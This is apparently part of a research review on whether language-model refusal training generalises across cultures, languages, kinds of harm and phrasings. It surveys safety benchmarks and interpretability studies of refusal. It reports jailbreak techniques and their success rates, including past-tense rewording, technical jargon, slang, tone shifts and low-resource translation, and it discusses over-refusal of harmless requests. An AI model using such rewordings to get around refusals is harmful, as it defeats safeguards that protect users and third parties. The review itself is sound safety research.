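The model initially did worse on the Indonesia-specific prompts than on the general ones, but training reduced unsafe answers to both by about the same proportion. Much of this reduction carried over to Javanese, which was not in the training data. Azmi and colleagues didn't train a version on general prompts alone, so their experiment can't show how much the Indonesian examples contributed. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports an even larger reduction in an older Mistral model, whose harmful output fell from 71.96% to 3.07% after training on culturally informed preferences.

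### When a warning is better than a refusal

Refusing is often the wrong response to a request that touches on a local norm. If a user plans to give a Chinese colleague a green hat, for example, the model should warn them that the gift may offend rather than refuse to discuss gifts. Yin and colleagues built SafeWorld to test whether models can choose appropriately among four types of response.

| What the user describes or asks | Expected response |
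|---|---|
| A plan that breaks a norm or law in a named place | Help, and point out the problem |
| A plan that would break norms in some places, with no place named | Help, and explain where it could cause trouble |
| A comparison of two groups' norms or laws, or a way to impose one group's rules on another | Decline |
| A plan that follows local norms and laws | Help without a warning |

The test's queries are based on norms and laws that GPT-4-turbo listed, 100 for each of the 50 most populous countries, plus rules it added for particular regions and ethnic groups. Other software checked the lists against the web, and local annotators reviewed them. GPT-4-turbo then turned the verified rules into queries, and 2,342 of these passed further checks. A model should refuse only about one in six of them.

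All 11 models gave the expected type of response between 27% and 30% of the time, while a model that always helped without a warning would have scored about 31% if every query counted equally. Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. GPT-4-turbo mentioned just 38% of the relevant rules on average, even though it had originally supplied them. With the correct rules in its prompt, it mentioned 51% of them but still gave the expected type of response only 33% of the time.

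Training on examples of the right behaviour helped more. The team trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 45,746 preference pairs. The rejected answer in each pair either gave the wrong type of response or cited the wrong rule. The trained model chose the expected type 47% of the time and mentioned 52% of the relevant rules. Its results also differed less between regions. It mentioned 57% of the relevant rules for Western countries and 54% for others, compared with 40% and 31% for GPT-4o. GPT-4-turbo wrote the queries and did much of the grading, which may have favoured a model trained on similar material, but human evaluators from nine countries also preferred the trained model to GPT-4o.

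SafeWorld's models date from 2024 or earlier. Choi and colleagues tested 37 newer models for 10 countries, using scenarios that mention a sensitive detail only in passing. In one, a user in Türkiye asks for help with a task that includes throwing away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. Models that resisted attempts to obtain harmful answers did not always detect such details, so a high refusal rate is not good evidence of cultural awareness.

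### The same models on translated and local prompts

To test whether models are less likely to refuse local harms, researchers need to give the same models both translated and local prompts. *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 Thai prompts. About half were translated from an English dataset, and the rest reflected Thai culture and society. Models consistently gave more harmful answers to the Thai-specific prompts, but the two sets covered different topics, which could explain the difference. In the Indonesian tests, local topics were among the areas where models did worst, but they did even worse on misinformation.

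Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *TukaBench*. They translated 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a standard English test set, into seven African languages. They also made a second version of these prompts with African settings, for instance by replacing a generic exam with Ugandan school exams. A third set has 343 new prompts about local harms. People in Nigeria wrote these in English, and native speakers translated them and adapted the details for each language.

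The team also tested all three sets in English, so the effect of the cultural setting can be separated from that of the language. The table shows harmful response rates for four of the models and the average for all nine models that have detailed results. The figures for African languages are averages across the languages tested.

| Model | Original prompts, English | African settings, English | Nigerian-written, English | Original prompts, African languages | African settings, African languages | Nigerian-written, African languages |
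|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 9.3% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.8% | 4.4% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% | 17.0% | 22.7% | 32.1% | 37.7% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 22.2% | 19.3% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| **Average of nine models** | **5.8%** | **17.0%** | **22.5%** | **15.3%** | **20.5%** | **20.1%** |

In English, moving the prompts to African settings nearly tripled the average rate of harmful answers. Since the language was the same, the models must have had trouble with the content. Claude Opus 4.8 gave more harmful answers to the Nigerian-written prompts in English than in African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-3.2 also had trouble with language, as translation alone sharply raised their rates on the original prompts. Training on a translated English dataset might help with the language problem,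 but it would not provide examples of the local content that caused trouble in English.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the setting, because the prompts adapted to African settings usually also contain more names and details than the originals. As with MultiJail, developers may also have trained models on the original prompts, which have been public since 2024. The team removed Nigerian-written prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which raised the rate of harmful answers for that set. They didn't filter the adapted prompts this way, yet those still got many more harmful answers than the originals in English.

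Results in the African languages are less certain because the grading model agreed with native speakers on only 65% of answers. Agreement was 80% in Swahili but 57% in Amharic. Models also gave many more irrelevant answers in African languages, which may have lowered the harmful response rates.

### Regional and government tests

Governments have begun to organise tests across countries, but these provide little direct evidence about whether models refuse local harms. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that audits AI systems, ran a red-teaming exercise with more than 350 people from nine Asian countries, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Participants tried to get biased answers from four models. The in-person event had two rounds, one in English and one in both English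 and the participants' own languages (University of Tokyo, 2024).

The exercise tested for stereotypes, not refusal, but it showed why a single list of topics is not enough. The organisers told GovInsider that race was a more prominent source of stereotypes in Singapore, while religion or geography mattered more in some other countries (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, 2026). The next edition had participants from 14 countries but tested for data leaks instead (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026), so it can't show whether the bias had decreased.

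The test with the Eliot prompt was a joint project of national AI safety institutes and other public bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. For privacy, results in English were worse than in several other languages.

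Because the prompts were translations, these results mainly show how well refusal carried over between languages. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation was insufficient and that testers should adapt prompts to each culture. They also found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect, because a blunt "no" would seem impolite. A grader that looks only for standard refusal phrases could therefore miss them.

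The institutes' next joint test, on AI agents, also started with English datasets, which participants translated into eight languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how the institutes divided the work in the earlier test. Kenya reviewed the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis, but didn't choose the models or define the measures. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore built the tools that applied them.

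### Local norms or a common minimum?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should follow each country's norms or apply the same minimum standard everywhere. *BabelSafe* (2026) defines safety by local regulations and cultural norms, and derives its test prompts from 17 regional regulatory sources. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2026) also argues that safety includes local values and regulations. One argument for this approach is that a supposedly universal standard will reflect the assumptions of whoever writes it, often people working in English. Another is that users are subject to local laws, so bad advice could get them arrested.

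One objection to having models enforce local norms is that some of those norms are oppressive. ThaiSafetyBench treats content that could undermine reverence for the monarchy as harmful, and its makers withheld the 65 prompts in that category to comply with Thai regulations. Under IndoSafety, models should refuse to advocate regional separatism. A model that followed such rules could help suppress peaceful criticism or a minority's political demands. A developer could instead set a common minimum that requires models to refuse help with violence, fraud or persecution in every country, without also enforcing local bans on dissent or blasphemy.

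Local norms can also be hard to establish. Yin and colleagues note that some Indian states ban cow slaughter while others, such as West Bengal, allow it. Choi and colleagues relied on two university-educated native speakers per country, whose views may differ from those of poorer people or minorities. The language of a prompt also doesn't reliably show which country's rules apply. In the joint test, the Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but reviewers judged the answers by the laws and culture relevant to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

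Even a developer who prefers a common minimum needs local examples. A model has to know something about the Philippines to understand why the question about the Badjao is demeaning, but the objection rests on a general principle against discrimination. Prejudice against the group might be common where the question was written. A model can therefore know about a local norm without accepting it as a reason to refuse.

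A model can also tell users about a law without enforcing it. Choi and colleagues include laws against blasphemy and insulting a monarch in their cultural test, which scores models on noticing the risk, not on refusing. A warning may be enough for a traveller, but not for someone who asks for help arranging a child marriage that local law permits, because the harm falls on the child. In such cases, a developer has to choose between following the local rule and applying the same minimum standard everywhere. Developers can't avoid this choice by adopting SafeWorld's rule that models should decline to compare legal systems, since it could stop a model from saying that a law allowing child marriage is worse than one forbidding it.

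Training a model on local prompts may make it refuse too broadly, because a bare refusal doesn't indicate which country's rule it reflects. A model that learned to refuse Indonesian separatist requests might also refuse to write a speech for Scottish independence. Azmi and colleagues measured the safety of their retrained model only in Indonesian and two regional languages of Indonesia, so their results don't show whether refusals spread in this way.

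## Does refusal learned on one kind of harm extend to other kinds?

No dataset includes every kind of harm, so developers depend on refusal extending from the kinds in their data to those that aren't. The experiment with Aya 23 gave some reason to expect that it will, since training on global harms alone more than halved the model's harmful answers to local prompts. But both sets of prompts covered the same nine kinds of harm, so the result is only weak evidence about kinds missing from the training data.

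Tests of finished models can't show whether refusal extends from one kind of harm to another, because developers have usually trained these models to refuse many kinds. Researchers need to start with a model that has never learned to refuse and control which harms its training covers.

### Training on harassment or illegal acts alone

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They first fine-tuned the pretrained version of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on everyday instructions with helpful answers, which produced a "helpful-only" model with no training in refusal. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half of them harmless requests with helpful answers and half harmful prompts with safe answers. The harmful prompts covered many kinds of harm for the "broad" models, and only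 harassment or only illegal acts for the "narrow" ones. Every copy was trained on the same number of harmful prompts, so the amount of data can't explain differences between them.

A larger model wrote the safe answers by criticising and revising harmful ones according to a constitution, a written list of principles. The team repeated the experiment with four constitutions. Three drew on moral theories: consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (based on duties) and virtue ethics (based on good character). The fourth required the assistant to be subordinate to humans. This produced four broad models and eight narrow ones.

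The team wanted one kind of harm to be entirely new to each narrow model. They had Claude and Gemini check 700 candidate prompts about harassment for chemical or biological content, and removed the two that had any. Claude and Gemini also checked 700 prompts about illegal acts for misinformation and found none. The paper's main text implies a wider filter, but its appendix describes checks only for these two left-out kinds of harm. The prompts about illegal acts may therefore have included some about drugs or hacking.

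The test used 240 HarmBench prompts with five answers to each, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. The table shows harmful response rates averaged across the four constitutions.

| Kind of harm | Helpful-only model | Trained on many kinds | Trained on harassment | Trained on illegal acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 98% | 10% | 39% (left out) | 9% |
| Cybercrime | 89% | 12% | 32% | 15% |
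| Harassment | 86% | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Illegal acts | 93% | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| Misinformation | 91% | 9% | 27% | 20% (left out) |
| Other harms | 96% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
| **All 240 prompts** | **92%** | **9%** | **25%** | **13%** |

Refusal spread beyond the kind of harm in the training data. Even the worst narrow model, trained with harassment examples and the subordinate constitution, went from 92.1% harmful answers to 35.8%. On average, training on harassment achieved about 81% of the reduction from broad training, and training on illegal acts about 95%.

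With the virtue-ethics constitution, the harassment-trained model still gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the prompts, five times the broad model's 4.4%. Both sets of narrow models fell furthest behind the broad ones on the kind of harm the team had deliberately left out. Depending on the constitution, the harassment-trained models gave harmful answers to between 32% and 44% of the chemical and biological prompts, and the models trained on illegal acts did so for between 13% and 29% of the misinformation prompts. The narrow models' strong results on other kinds of harm may partly reflect training examples that overlapped with those kinds.

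The safe answers probably helped refusal spread to other kinds of harm because they gave reasons that apply to many requests, such as the harm to a colleague or a duty to respect others. The results may therefore not hold for models trained on refusals without reasons. Del Pinal and colleagues don't report how often their models refused harmless requests, so some of the apparent transfer could be a general reluctance to answer. Half of the training examples were helpful answers, but a similar precaution did not prevent over-refusal in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

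### The missing copyright prompts

HarmBench also has prompts that ask a model to reproduce copyrighted text. Del Pinal and colleagues excluded these prompts because even the broad models did badly on them, as did larger models with full safety training. They think the most likely cause is a lack of good copyright examples in their training prompts, though the guidance on copyright in their constitutions may also have been poor.

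If the team is right about the training data, copyright is the only kind of harm in HarmBench that was missing from the broad models' training data, and refusal did not extend to it. A request for a chapter of a novel resembles any other request for text, with no threat or obvious victim. Training on a variety of plainly dangerous requests may do little to teach a model to refuse harmful requests that look ordinary.

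The evidence for this is weak, because the paper gives no figures for the copyright prompts and the team didn't design the experiment to test them. Still, dropping a category after seeing poor results makes the average transfer look better than it was. The figures in the table apply to harms that are more alike than the full range of requests a developer might want a model to refuse.

### Which kinds of harm carry over best

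Training on illegal acts probably worked better than training on harassment because it is a wider category. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported a similar pattern two years earlier. Unlike ordinary refusal training, its method disrupts the model's internal activity as the model begins to produce harmful text. The researchers divided their data into six kinds of harm, trained a separate model on each, and attacked every model with prompts of all six kinds. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected better against other kinds of harm than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. How well a model resisted a kind of harm depended largely on how similar that kind was to its training data.

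Guard models show some transfer too. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small classifier trained on WildGuardMix with four randomly chosen risk topics removed. It recognised harmful prompts on three of those topics about as well as a version trained on the full dataset. But a guard model only labels prompts, so this is evidence that harmful prompts on different topics resemble each other, not that a chatbot would refuse them.

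Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, found even stronger transfer in models that already had safety training. They located the parts of a model most involved in refusing one kind of request, then adjusted only those parts to make refusal more likely. Strengthening Llama 3.1 8B's refusal of crime prompts also raised its refusal rate from 65% to 100% on a set of legal-advice prompts and from 67.5% to 97.5% on sexual content. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%.

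The kind of harm used for the adjustment hardly seemed to matter. The Llama model refused 80% of health prompts after an adjustment based on health and 90% after one based on crime. That difference means little because the test has only ten prompts for each of its 44 categories, but it gives no sign that matching examples worked better. Since the model had already learned to refuse many kinds of harm, the adjustment probably strengthened an existing tendency. Gemma 3 4B refused only 10% of the health prompts before adjustment, and no adjustment raised that figure above 70%.

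### Removing refusal from one kind of harm

Researchers have also tested whether training a model to stop refusing requests on one topic makes it refuse less on others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two models to stop refusing either cybersecurity requests or a broad group of prompts that GPT-3.5 had classified as "safety". The table shows the share of prompts the models refused on five of the seven topics tested.

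| Topic | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | Mistral, safety refusals removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | Qwen, safety refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 37% | 98% | 91% | 18% |
| Bias | 97% | 95% | 40% | 100% | 95% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
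| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 10% | 32% | 32% | 25% |

Removing refusals on cybersecurity had little effect on most other topics, although Mistral's refusal rate on safety fell by 30 percentage points. Removing refusals on safety had much wider effects, and in both models it reduced refusal on cybersecurity almost as much as targeting cybersecurity directly. The breadth of the targeted topic again seems to matter, but the Qwen comparison is not quite fair. The team had to retrain all of Qwen's weights to remove its safety refusals, but trained only a small set of added weights to remove its cybersecurity refusals. The Mistral experiments used the same method for both topics.

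Mushtaq and colleagues then looked at the models' internal activity from before the retraining. In Mistral, the pattern for cybersecurity prompts overlapped mainly with the one for safety prompts, while the pattern for safety prompts overlapped with those for every other topic. The damage from retraining spread between topics that overlapped in this way. This match is suggestive at most, because they removed only two topics. If it holds up, a developer could measure how similarly a model represents different kinds of harm to estimate in advance which kinds a set of training examples will help it refuse.

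### A character learned in pretraining

One of the two main explanations for why refusal spreads is the persona selection model, which Del Pinal and colleagues favour. On this view, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and later training draws one of them out. A few hundred examples of an assistant declining to help with harassment would make the model imitate someone conscientious, who would also decline to help with poisons or fraud.

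This idea comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this happens about as much in a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training as in the ordinary version. Narrow training can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly even if the model never learned to refuse, as one would expect if the characters came from pretraining.

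Del Pinal and colleagues asked their models about 360 statements of moral belief to test whether the models had taken on particular characters. The helpful-only model agreed with 63% of the deontological statements and 61% of the utilitarian ones. After training on harassment examples with deontological answers, the model agreed with 96% of the deontological statements and 35% of the utilitarian ones. After training with consequentialist answers, it agreed with 32% and 84%, respectively. The two trained models should have given similar answers if training had only drawn out a generic "good assistant".

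These shifts are large for training examples that dealt only with harassment, but they don't show that a character from pretraining caused the refusals. The training answers stated their moral theory openly, with the deontological answers referring to categorical duties and inviolable dignity, and the consequentialist answers to welfare and outcomes. A model could learn to repeat these ideas and then agree with statements that express them. The results for the other two constitutions gave less support. The helpful-only model already agreed with 93% of the virtue-ethics statements, so agreement could not rise much, and the broad subordinate model mostly hedged.

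Researchers also haven't settled why narrow training can cause broad misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes several competing accounts. One is that a general change in behaviour is easier to learn than one restricted to a single topic, because it lowers the training loss more and is more stable. Another is that models store many features in overlapping ways, so changing one also changes its neighbours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have used different models and training methods, which makes it hard to test these accounts against one another.

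### A shared signal for harm

The other explanation is that models represent different kinds of harm in a similar way. If a prompt about harassment and a prompt about poison activate the same internal signal, training the model to refuse when that signal is strong will affect how it responds to both.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found evidence that different kinds of harmful answers depend on some of the same weights in Llama and Qwen models. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely a harmful answer would become if that weight were zero. They then zeroed the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. This changed at most 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

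They then chose the weights using prompts about one kind of harm and tested the model on another, after excluding prompts that belonged to both. Removing the weights identified from malware prompts also sharply reduced the model's ability to write harmful text involving hate speech, physical harm and adult content, even with its refusals disabled. The sets of weights for malware and physical harm overlapped substantially, while a set for trivia questions barely overlapped with either.

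However, these weights produce harmful answers, and Orgad and colleagues found that refusal depends on a largely different set. The shared mechanism behind harmful answers also seems to develop during safety training. In a series of Olmo 3 checkpoints, it became clearly separable from other abilities only in the later stages, especially after preference training. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the researchers found no such separation after disabling refusals. Del Pinal and colleagues started from a Mistral model without safety training, so this mechanism may not have existed when their narrow training began.

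The study also weakens the comparison with emergent misalignment. Removing the weights behind harmful answers did not prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned after training on bad medical or financial advice, because that misalignment depended on other weights. How narrow training corrupts a model's general behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how refusal spreads.

### What is left when the shared signal is removed

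A shared signal doesn't rule out separate ones for particular harms. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, isolated these in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They calculated a harmfulness direction for each of 11 kinds of harm, using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and sentences, and a general direction from pairs of every kind. They then subtracted the part of each specific direction that the general one accounts for:

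residual = v_c − (v_c · g) g

Here v_c is the direction for one kind of harm before scaling, and g is the general direction scaled to a length of 1. Suppose a model represents each prompt with only two numbers, g is (0.6, 0.8), and v_c is (5, 5). Their dot product is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, so the shared part is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting this from v_c leaves the residual, (0.8, −0.6), which has no overlap with the general direction.

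The researchers added each residual to the models' activity on harmless instructions and asked the models whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate and adult content often changed the answer from no to yes in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, including those for fraud and malware, had little or no effect, so most of what marks these categories as harmful seems to lie in the shared signal. The categories ranked in nearly the same order by effect size in every model.

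The residuals could also cause refusals, but less predictably. In Qwen, strengthening the residual for hate raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, yet the model refused only 1.0% of them. Strengthening the one for illegal activity raised that share by only 5.1 points, but the model refused 7.1% of the time. Because the residuals were strengthened artificially, these figures don't show how many everyday refusals depend on them.

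In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 types of refusal, some for harmful requests and others for requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other groups.

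Kasliwal and colleagues' work supports the same conclusion. They selected parts of Llama for each kind of harm, and the selections for any two kinds had an average overlap of 0.571 (the number of parts in both selections divided by the number in either). Two random selections of the same size would overlap by about 0.11. So refusals of different kinds of harm have much in common but are not identical.

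Models may also differ in what triggers refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal followed a signal for harm in two of the four models it tested and broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear. Refusal trained on one kind of harm might therefore extend to other kinds differently in each model.

For models that already have safety training, a shared signal is the better-supported explanation, because several teams have found one and shown that changing it affects refusal of many kinds of harm. It also fits the copyright result better. A request for a book chapter may not activate the signal, whereas a model with a conscientious character would presumably respect copyright too. For a model that has never learned to refuse, it is unclear which explanation holds. Both could be partly right, and none of these studies compared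 a model's internal activity before and after training it to refuse a single kind of harm.

### Harms that take expertise to recognise

The narrow-training results come from one small model, which the team trained only once for each combination of constitution and data. Larger models might generalise more widely, because they know more about how harms are related, but they might also learn the narrow pattern more exactly.

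A more serious limit is that the test prompts were obviously harmful. One of the additional prompts in the chemical and biological category asks where to buy party drugs, which a model can recognise as a problem without knowing any chemistry. A specialist might ask about a laboratory step that looks routine but is dangerous in combination with others. Training on harassment can teach a model to act on harm it recognises, but it can't teach the chemistry a model needs to recognise the harm in a question like that.

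*SoSBench* (2025) introduced a test of hazardous requests in six scientific fields, which would be better suited to this question. The paper didn't test narrow refusal training, but it examined two models from which others had removed hazardous knowledge, mainly in biology and chemistry. These models gave harmful answers slightly less often, mostly because they had become worse at biology, and the benefit did not extend to other subjects. Removing knowledge is different from teaching refusal, so this is only indirect evidence that safety gains may spread less easily between technical fields.

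Refusal is also harder to measure on expert topics. A small model may give a harmless answer to a technical request because it doesn't know the harmful one, and *SoSBench* distinguishes this from a deliberate refusal.

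## Do models learn to refuse the harm or the wording?

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may have learned to react to their wording rather than the harm. Researchers can test this by rewording a harmful request without changing what it asks for and checking whether the model still refuses. Rewording often leads to many more harmful answers. The results are hard to interpret, though, because a new wording can also change what the request asks for.

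### Requests in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into a question about the past, as "Explain how to bake bread" might become "How did people bake bread?" They tried 20 versions of each request and counted the request as successful if any version got a harmful answer. They then repeated the test with the future tense. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded, as judged by GPT-4.

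| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

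R2D2, a research model, had extra training against an automated attack, but that training evidently did not help here. Llama 3 did best, but it was also the only model given an added instruction to encourage refusal.

A person who asked only once would succeed less often than these figures suggest. With a single past-tense version of each request, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 57% of requests, compared with 1% when asked directly. Its rate after 20 attempts also depended on the grader, and was 65% instead of 88% when Llama 3 graded the answers.

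The change from commands to questions can't explain the whole effect, because the future-tense versions were also questions and worked less well on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history.

Putting requests in the past tense got most models to answer nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm, but fewer of those about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think that requests about harassment or sex contain more conspicuous words, which remain when the tense changes and can be enough to prompt a refusal.

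### Adding past-tense refusals to the training data

To find out whether different training data would close the gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They also mixed varying numbers of ordinary conversations into the training data. The number of refusals stayed at 394, so a higher share of refusals means fewer ordinary conversations. The table's totals are calculated from those shares, and its last column gives the refusal rate on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

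| Share of refusals in the training mix | Total examples | Harmful answers, past tense | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | About 19,700 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | About 7,900 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | About 3,900 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | About 1,300 | 0% | 61% |

This is evidence about training data because the model and the training service stayed the same, and a few hundred new examples changed the result. The model also refused past-tense requests that were not in those examples, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden questions. It must already have been able to detect harm in a question about the past. The most likely explanation is that its original safety training included few such questions, although OpenAI has not published that data.

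The three mixes with the most refusals are weak evidence, because a model that refuses 22% or more of harmless requests may have learned to refuse requests in general. The 2% mix is more convincing, since harmful answers fell by 50 percentage points while refusals of harmless requests rose by only three. But the experiment didn't include a model trained on 394 present-tense refusal examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tense of the examples and how much from additional refusal training.

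Andriushchenko and Flammarion also did not report a separate test on harmless questions about the past, which are the requests this training is most likely to make a model wrongly refuse. The model might now refuse a student who asks how a dictatorship spread its propaganda, and the over-refusal rates in the table would not necessarily reveal it.

### Does refusal extend to languages but not tenses?

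Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that refusal training generalises across languages but not across tenses. Their evidence on languages comes from other researchers, including an experiment by Li, Yong and Bach. They cite this experiment as a result about refusal, although it measured toxic text.

The results for low-resource languages don't support such a sharp contrast. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 53% of prompts in Zulu, close to GPT-4o's 57% with one past-tense attempt per prompt. The models and prompts differed, so these figures can't show which gap was larger, but both were large.

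The claim fits GPT-4o better. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on plain HarmBench requests in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and found that it answered between 3% and 8% of them unsafely. For Claude Sonnet 4, the range was 1.5% to 6%. GPT-4o's refusals therefore held up across languages, though they didn't hold up when the tense changed. By contrast, Llama 3.1 refused only about a third of harmful prompts in low-resource languages.

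Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that a model represents translations of a sentence in much the same way but must represent its past-tense and present-tense versions differently. They did not measure this. The claim about translations is also doubtful for languages such as Amharic, where researchers have found that the signals that distinguish harmful requests in English are weak or missing.

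### Newer models and the past tense

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a test of both companies' models on 60 prohibited questions, altered in about 20 ways, including rewording them in the past tense. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the alterations but were weakest against the past tense. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more consistently than either company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

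OpenAI doesn't give separate rates for past-tense requests, so the size of the improvement since 2024 is unknown. It also found that the automatic grader made many errors and tended to mark an answer as harmful when a model redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly. After reading the answers, OpenAI attributed most of the apparent difference between the Claude models and its own reasoning models to these errors.

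In 2024, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview still answered about four in five harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Many of the answers gave only general information, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider these failures less serious than one would expect from the rates. The filter OpenAI had placed in front of the o1 models was also sensitive to wording. It blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

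No published work seems to repeat the test on the leading text models of 2026. For image generators, *PAST2HARM* (2026) found that changing only the verb worked much less well than a fuller historical rewording, which suggests that tense is only part of the effect.

### Slang, technical terms and tone

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of writing styles. They collected 440 requests, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm, worded them all as commands, and then rewrote them in other styles. The table shows how often five of the eight models fulfilled the original requests, and how many percentage points each style raised or lowered that rate.

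| Model | Original commands | Question | Slang | Uncommon dialect | Technical terms | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +12 | +14 | +19 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 | +3 | +6 | +15 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | −1 | +9 | +10 | +10 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 | −4 | −4 | +17 | +12 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −13 | −11 | 0 | +16 | +2 |

The starting rates are high partly because the set includes requests that many developers allow, such as requests for legal advice. Of these styles, only technical terms made all eight models more compliant, by 8 to 19 points. This may be because models rely on plain alarming words, which technical terms often replace, but technical terms may also make a user sound like a professional with a good reason to ask.

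Turning commands into questions hardly affected GPT-4o, so the question form probably contributed little to its failures on past-tense prompts. The same change made Mistral refuse more. Xie and colleagues point out that every prompt in AdvBench, a public test set, is a command, so a model's AdvBench score may be better or worse than its score on the same requests phrased as questions.

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested whether tone affects what 16 models refuse. They rewrote prompts from three public datasets in 11 tones, such as fearful, curious or threatening, and report that this raised the rate of harmful answers by up to 57 percentage points. The largest increase was in a small Llama model, whose rate on HarmBench rose from 7.0% to 64.5%. The higher rate appears to count a prompt as a success if any of the 11 tones produced a harmful answer.

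The rates for single tones are much lower. On HarmBench, the average across all models ranged from 2.3% for a passive-aggressive tone to 13.8% for a curious one. The original wording averaged about 10%, calculated from Panda and Rai's figures for each model. If the two sets of figures are comparable, curiosity and fear made harmful answers only slightly more common, while angry, scolding and threatening tones made them less common. A hostile tone doesn't make a request for malware any more dangerous, so models that refuse it more often would be responding to the wording.

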